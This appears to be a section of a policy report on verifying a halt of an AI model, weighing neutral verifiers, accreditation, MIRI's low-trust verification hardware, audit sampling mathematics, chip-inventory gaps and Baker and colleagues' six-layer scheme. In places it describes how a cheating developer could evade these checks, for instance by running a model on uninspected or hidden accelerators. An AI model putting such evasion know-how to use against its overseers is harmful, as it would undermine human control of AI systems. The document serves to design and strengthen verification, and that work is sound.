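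Basing a verifier in a neutral country does not guarantee its independence. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments, many of which presumably valued its nationality. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged the machines. A neutral verifier can also depend on a great power for banking, software and cloud services. When the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the court's location in The Hague did not protect them. Neutral inspectors would also have to enter data centres in places such as Virginia or Inner Mongolia, where they would be subject to American or Chinese law.

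An international body would have firmer legal protection than a private company, because the staff of such bodies usually have immunity for their official acts. It could recruit from many countries, keep a permanent team, and develop methods that would be too expensive to develop for a single halt. Smaller countries might trust it more than a deal between two powers.

But member states can also use an international body for their own ends. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military, which gave every later host reason to suspect inspectors. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation, and member states voted him out. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year, but he had already been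 replaced. A body set up by treaty would also take years to create. The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency.

Some groundwork could start sooner. To address the risks of AI that automates AI research, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together. A joint trial of a service halt would be a smaller project, in which each side could switch off an unimportant model for a week and see whether the other's experts could confirm the shutdown.

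### Accepting each other's accreditation

Countries already trust foreign inspectors in everyday trade. National accreditation bodies assess one another and then accept the laboratories and certifiers the others have accredited, so a factory needn't repeat every test for every market. China's CNAS and the American ANAB both take part. If both recognised one qualification for auditing a halt, the US government could accept a Chinese auditor's report without any American entering a Chinese data centre. This would be cheap and would protect secrets better than whole-lab inspection.

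Regulators would have existing testing rules to build on. China has required AI models to be registered and tested for several years, alongside technical standards, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from sharing advances in testing and safety. But a shared test is easier to trust than a shared conclusion, because each side can repeat the test on a model it has, while it can't repeat an inspection of a building it isn't allowed to enter.

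But an accredited auditor can be competent and impartial and still not be free to defy the state. The United States drew this distinction in 2025, when its communications regulator voted to stop recognising test laboratories owned or controlled by the Chinese government or other "foreign adversaries", even if they were properly accredited. The decision mostly affected the testing of phones, routers and household electronics. Mutual recognition could work well for a halt between allies such as Britain and the United States, but between the United States and China it would most likely first fail in a crisis, when it was needed.

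### Equipment that neither side has to trust

Another approach is to build machines that work even if both sides act in bad faith. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that the company under inspection and its government are colluding to cheat, and that the verifier and its government are colluding to steal secrets. The design therefore doesn't depend on the verifier being independent of its government.

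The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Network taps give the verifier signed hashes of what the AI hardware did, much as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, and the records stay on site.
2. The verifier later names a random sample. The company has to feed those records into an isolated evaluation room.
3. Machines in the room rerun the work, check that it matches the records, and release an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as "only permitted models ran".
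4. Separate, very simple processors, from different supply chains, repeat the security-critical steps and compare results. A chip that one government had tampered with would disagree with the others.

Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". Monitoring taps could use off-the-shelf parts and fit existing data centres. Cankaya wants them to cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware they monitor, and to take weeks or months to install.

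The system could check that a company uses only AI systems on an approved list, including internally. Halting a model would then mean taking it off the list. Random sampling suits this check well. If the verifier checked one request in 10,000, and engineers secretly sent the halted model 20,000 requests a day, the verifier would have an 86 per cent chance of checking at least one of those requests on the first day and a more than 99 per cent chance within three days. These odds are the chances of detection only if the taps record the requests and the model can be identified in the evaluation room.

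Whole-lab inspection and MIRI's system take nearly opposite approaches. Choussat and Khoja accept that secrets will leak and want inspectors in place as soon as governments agree. Cankaya tries to reveal nothing except the agreed answer, which means the engineering has to work before the system can be used. The draft invites experts to find its mistakes and discusses the problem of false alarms. A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, because of a software fault or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If a cheat can always blame a cosmic ray, the threat of detection deters much less. The two sides would need to agree on a series of further disclosures that ends in a verdict. They might still be arguing about the cause well after a 30-day halt was over.

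The system still needs human inspectors to make sure that the taps are on the right cables and that nobody brings in extra hardware. Cankaya suggests cameras, sensors and perhaps vetted guards of diverse backgrounds, as well as mixed teams of inspectors who watch one another. Nationality therefore still matters, although these people check cables and seals and don't need to read a company's messages.

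How soon any of this could work is disputed. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could with about five years of serious effort. They assumed that the rules would have to cover secret and military uses, which might not be necessary for a halt of one commercial model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out alternative thresholds, at least one of which equipment would have to reach before the author felt confident that checks on inference could substantially slow hidden training. The equipment would have to account for more than 95 per cent of a data centre's computation, wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden information could escape. The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these thresholds.

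The 95 per cent threshold would be far too loose for a halt, because a few unexplained accelerators can run a copy of the model.

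## Combining the three kinds of evidence: a worked example

Chip makers, cloud providers and auditors each see different evidence, so a relying party will probably have to combine their reports. The company in this example and the figures about it and its verifiers are invented.

In this example, a developer uses 500,000 accelerators and says it has halted a model for 90 days. It rents 300,000 of them from two large clouds, keeps 150,000 in its own data centres and rents the other 50,000 from small hosting firms. The chip makers use their sales records and serial numbers to establish the total. The two clouds certify that the model did not run on their machines. They can do this because they operate the software that loads the models, as Amazon does on Bedrock. If they only rented out the hardware, the auditor would have to check the logs from those machines as well.

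The auditor covers the remaining 200,000 accelerators by sampling workload logs. If each machine holds eight accelerators and logs one record per hour, the logs for the whole halt contain 54 million records. The auditor can compare only a small number of them with outside evidence.

### What 300 records can reveal

If a share *f* of the records breaks the halt, each random draw misses the breach with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* draws include at least one breach is

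1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 300 draws, this chance is about 95 per cent if *f* is 1 per cent, but only about 26 per cent if *f* is 0.1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, the auditor needs to draw roughly 3/*f* records, which is 3,000 if *f* is 0.1 per cent.

A breach that accounts for one per cent of these records is large, equivalent to 2,000 accelerators running the model for the whole 90 days. A single copy on eight accelerators would account for only 0.004 per cent of the records. A sample of 300 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them, and the auditor would need to sample about 75,000 records to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A brief breach is also hard to find. If the company used 2,000 accelerators for only one day, a sample of 300 would have about a 3 per cent chance of detecting it.

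The auditor can improve its chances by sampling the places where a breach is most likely. If the model ran on 500 accelerators at the small hosts, it would appear in 1 per cent of the hosts' records but only 0.25 per cent of all the records available to the auditor. A sample of 300 records from the hosts alone would include a breach 95 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for 300 drawn from all the records. The auditor should keep this choice secret, because a company that knew about it could run the model in its own buildings instead.

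If the company falsifies its records and comparison with outside evidence exposes a false record only half the time, *f* in the formula must be halved. The chance of detecting a 1 per cent breach then falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

### Where a cheat would run the model

The formula also assumes that the model ran on machines that somebody inspected. Let *c* be the probability that a cheating company would use those machines and not others. If the clouds' checks are as good as the auditor's sample, the overall chance of detection is

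*D* = *c* × [1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ]

For a 1 per cent breach and 300 records, *D* is about 86 per cent if *c* is 0.9, and 48 per cent if *c* is 0.5.

A relying party can use *D* to decide how far a clean report should reassure it. If its suspicion beforehand was *h*, and the verifiers never report a breach when the halt is real, its suspicion afterwards should be

*h*(1 − *D*) / [*h*(1 − *D*) + 1 − *h*]

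The table starts from a suspicion of 20 per cent.

| Share of records breaking the halt | Chance that 300 records include a breach | Suspicion after a clean report, *c* = 0.9 | Suspicion after a clean report, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 3.5% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 16% | 18% |
| 0.004% (one copy) | 1% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

The difference between 3.5 and 12 per cent could decide whether a rival joins the halt. A rival that would lose nine times as much by halting alone as it would gain from a joint halt needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the halt is real. It could join if *c* were 0.9, which leaves its suspicion at 3.5 per cent, but not if *c* were 0.5, which leaves it at 12 per cent. A larger sample wouldn't help when *c* is 0.5, because even a perfect check of every record would leave the rival's suspicion at 11 per cent.

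Inspecting 97 per cent of the machines does not justify setting *c* at 0.97, because a company that plans to cheat can use the other 3 per cent. Baker and colleagues note that in verification generally, a violator will pick the route with the lowest chance of being caught, so that route largely determines the strength of the whole system. They add that a violator might also combine small breaches along several routes.

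A high value of *c* makes sense if the main worry is a careless team that keeps using the model on its usual machines, but much less sense if the company's leaders planned the breach. If they used hidden machines that the verifiers had a 10 per cent chance of finding, a clean report would lower the relying party's suspicion from 20 to 18 per cent.

### A 3 per cent gap in the inventory

In the example, the chip makers can determine the total number of accelerators only to within 3 per cent, because of resales, repairs and chips still in boxes. That is half the error Dean and Larsen expect in a strengthened VCAD, but up to 15,000 accelerators could still be unlisted.

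Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives an idea of how much service they could provide. It describes a test that replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing software and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GPU on its GB300 system and 1.4 on the older H200, both running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at a target of 30 tokens a second. At those rates, 15,000 GB300s could serve about 860,000 agents at once, and 15,000 H200s about 21,000. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one and warns that it may have more room for improvement.

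A halted model would probably be more expensive to run than DeepSeek's. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could support. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, compared with 140 million to 700 million for agents running on today's most capable models. If the same proportions applied here, 15,000 GB300s could run roughly 15,000 to 75,000 agents on a top model, each working day and night, or about four times the hours of a full-time employee. That would be plenty for a company to keep using the halted model for its own research.

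If the halt agreement sets its limit in tokens, a different test is more useful. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that 288 GPUs, also GB300s, produced about 2.49 million tokens a second with an older DeepSeek model when processing requests in bulk. At the same rate per GPU, 15,000 GB300s would produce about 11 trillion tokens a day.

A gap of the same percentage also hides more service each year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A verifier who measured the gap only in computing capacity would therefore underestimate the growth in the service it hides.

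Better sales records would only partly close the gap, because they don't show where smuggled chips go. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at the start and install cameras to check that none left the building. This could begin immediately if the companies let the inspectors in. But verifying a halt would require an extremely accurate count. Even if inspectors tracked all but 0.3 per cent of the chips, 1,500 accelerators would remain unaccounted for, enough to run several thousand agents on a top model.

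### When the sources fail together

The chip makers, cloud providers and auditor in the example mostly check different things, so a clean result from one can't make up for a failure by another. They can back one another up when they look for the same thing, such as a cluster missing from the inventory. The chip makers might find serial numbers that match no listed machine, the cloud providers might have a bill for an unlisted account, and the auditor might find a payment that can't be traced to any listed machine.

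Suppose each of these checks would miss a hidden cluster 30 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of the time. But if something defeated all three at once in a fraction *r* of cases, the chance that they all missed it would be

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.3³

With *r* at 10 per cent, this comes to 12.4 per cent. If a relying party began with a 20 per cent suspicion of a hidden cluster, a clean result would lower it to 3 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly help, because the chance that all four missed the cluster would still be 10.7 per cent.

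The errors are most likely to be independent when each source works from its own records, employs its own staff and doesn't see the others' results before reporting its own. A chip maker's shipping records and a landlord's electricity bills meet this test fairly well, but two reports based on the halting company's own list of machines do not, even if different firms sign them.

One wrong assumption can defeat every check. If the company runs the hidden cluster through a subsidiary nobody has linked to it, the chip maker, the hosting firm and the auditor will all search under the wrong names. It would be better to have someone independently draw up the list of related companies than to have another auditor repeat the same search, which wouldn't correct the mistake.

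Two of the sources may also be the same company. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. If the example company rented TPUs from Google, Google would supply both the chip maker's count and the cloud's certificate. Different departments might produce the two documents, but the same executives could influence both.

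A government can have a similar effect on separate companies. If the chip maker, both clouds and the auditor are American, the US government could press all of them to overlook the same cluster. For a Chinese relying party, *r* therefore includes the chance of such pressure, and hiring another American verifier wouldn't reduce that chance. Evidence from outside the United States would help more if it could expose the breach without American cooperation. A foreign hosting firm's records would do this only for the firm's own machines.

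### The six layers

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for this kind of threat, in which a government might get chip designers, manufacturers, clouds and users to cheat together. They list halts among the rules the scheme could eventually verify, including a halt to the large-scale deployment of a model whose security risks are unmanageable. The scheme would cover a breach that used 15,000 accelerators throughout the 90-day halt, but not a breach that used one machine.

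Each of the scheme's six layers is meant to cover the whole problem, from checking declared work to finding hidden data centres, so that the others can still catch a breach if one fails. In the worked example, by contrast, the clouds and the auditor check the listed machines. The chip makers' count is the main safeguard against unlisted ones, so if it is wrong, there may be no second check for them.

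The table applies the layers to a halt. Its last column gives Baker and colleagues' view of whether each could find a small deployment.

| Layer | Use in a halt | Readiness in July 2025 | Small hidden deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of which model produced each answer | Needs development; existing features are probably hackable | Might find it |
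| Network taps | Devices on the cables between chips record data to compare with the declared work | Needs development; the strongest versions require redesigned hardware | Might find it |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings reveal work that the declared jobs don't explain | Needs development; technical problems remain unsolved | Unlikely to find it |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a breach in confidence | Ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness | Unlikely to find it |
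| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal a breach | Simple and well precedented, but of uncertain effectiveness | Unlikely to find it |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use elsewhere, but of uncertain effectiveness | Unlikely to find it |

The layers that are ready are among those least likely to find a small breach. Chip features and network taps might find one because they record what each chip is doing, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

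Chip features may be particularly expensive to fix, because security flaws in hardware often can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing all 500,000 accelerators in the example would cost $15 billion at $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100. Taps and sensors can be added to existing machines, but precise readings could require one device per accelerator.

Baker and colleagues count financial audits, suppliers' documents and the classification of work from outside measurements as supplementary evidence, because each is either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They would therefore regard much of the evidence in the worked example as supplementary, and would give more weight to tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Their standard is meant for a hostile state, and a commercial rival might accept weaker evidence.

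The layers can also strengthen one another. To defeat the chip features, a government might need engineers to find a flaw, alter a design or tamper with machines, and any of those engineers could reveal the effort. An expert who had worked in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues in an interview that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. But this protection weakens as AI does more of the engineering, because fewer people need to be involved.

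Research has picked up since Baker and colleagues found little or no work under way on most of the specific technical problems they listed. In May 2026 the safety research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety gathered more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The topics in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) include analog sensors, confidential computing and rerunning work to check it. Baker and colleagues want developers to run pilot programmes, then have expert attackers try to defeat the equipment before mass production. A company that halted a model now would have to rely mostly on records, inspections and people.

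### When the evidence conflicts

The three sources may also disagree. In the example, the chip makers might trace 512,000 accelerators to a company that listed 500,000. The missing 12,000 could be in a secret cluster, or the company could have sold them last year. The difference is within the 3 per cent margin, so it doesn't prove a breach. But a relying party that ignored every difference of this size would let the company hide up to 15,000 accelerators.

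Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the discrepancy, and then apply more intrusive checks to the machines concerned. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary shutdown of some clusters or impose a partial penalty. The company might settle the matter at the first stage by producing sales contracts for the 12,000 machines, which the auditor could confirm with the buyers. If the company refused to explain, the verifier could treat the refusal as a sign of a breach, as nuclear inspectors may do.

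If the auditor found the halted model on one of the clouds' machines, the relying party would also need to know whether the cloud had been involved. Baker and colleagues propose requiring clouds to report violations, since a provider should normally notice one on its own machines before an outside verifier does. Failure to report could then suggest complicity. That inference would be reasonable in this example, because the clouds operate the loading software, but unfair to a provider that only rented out the hardware.
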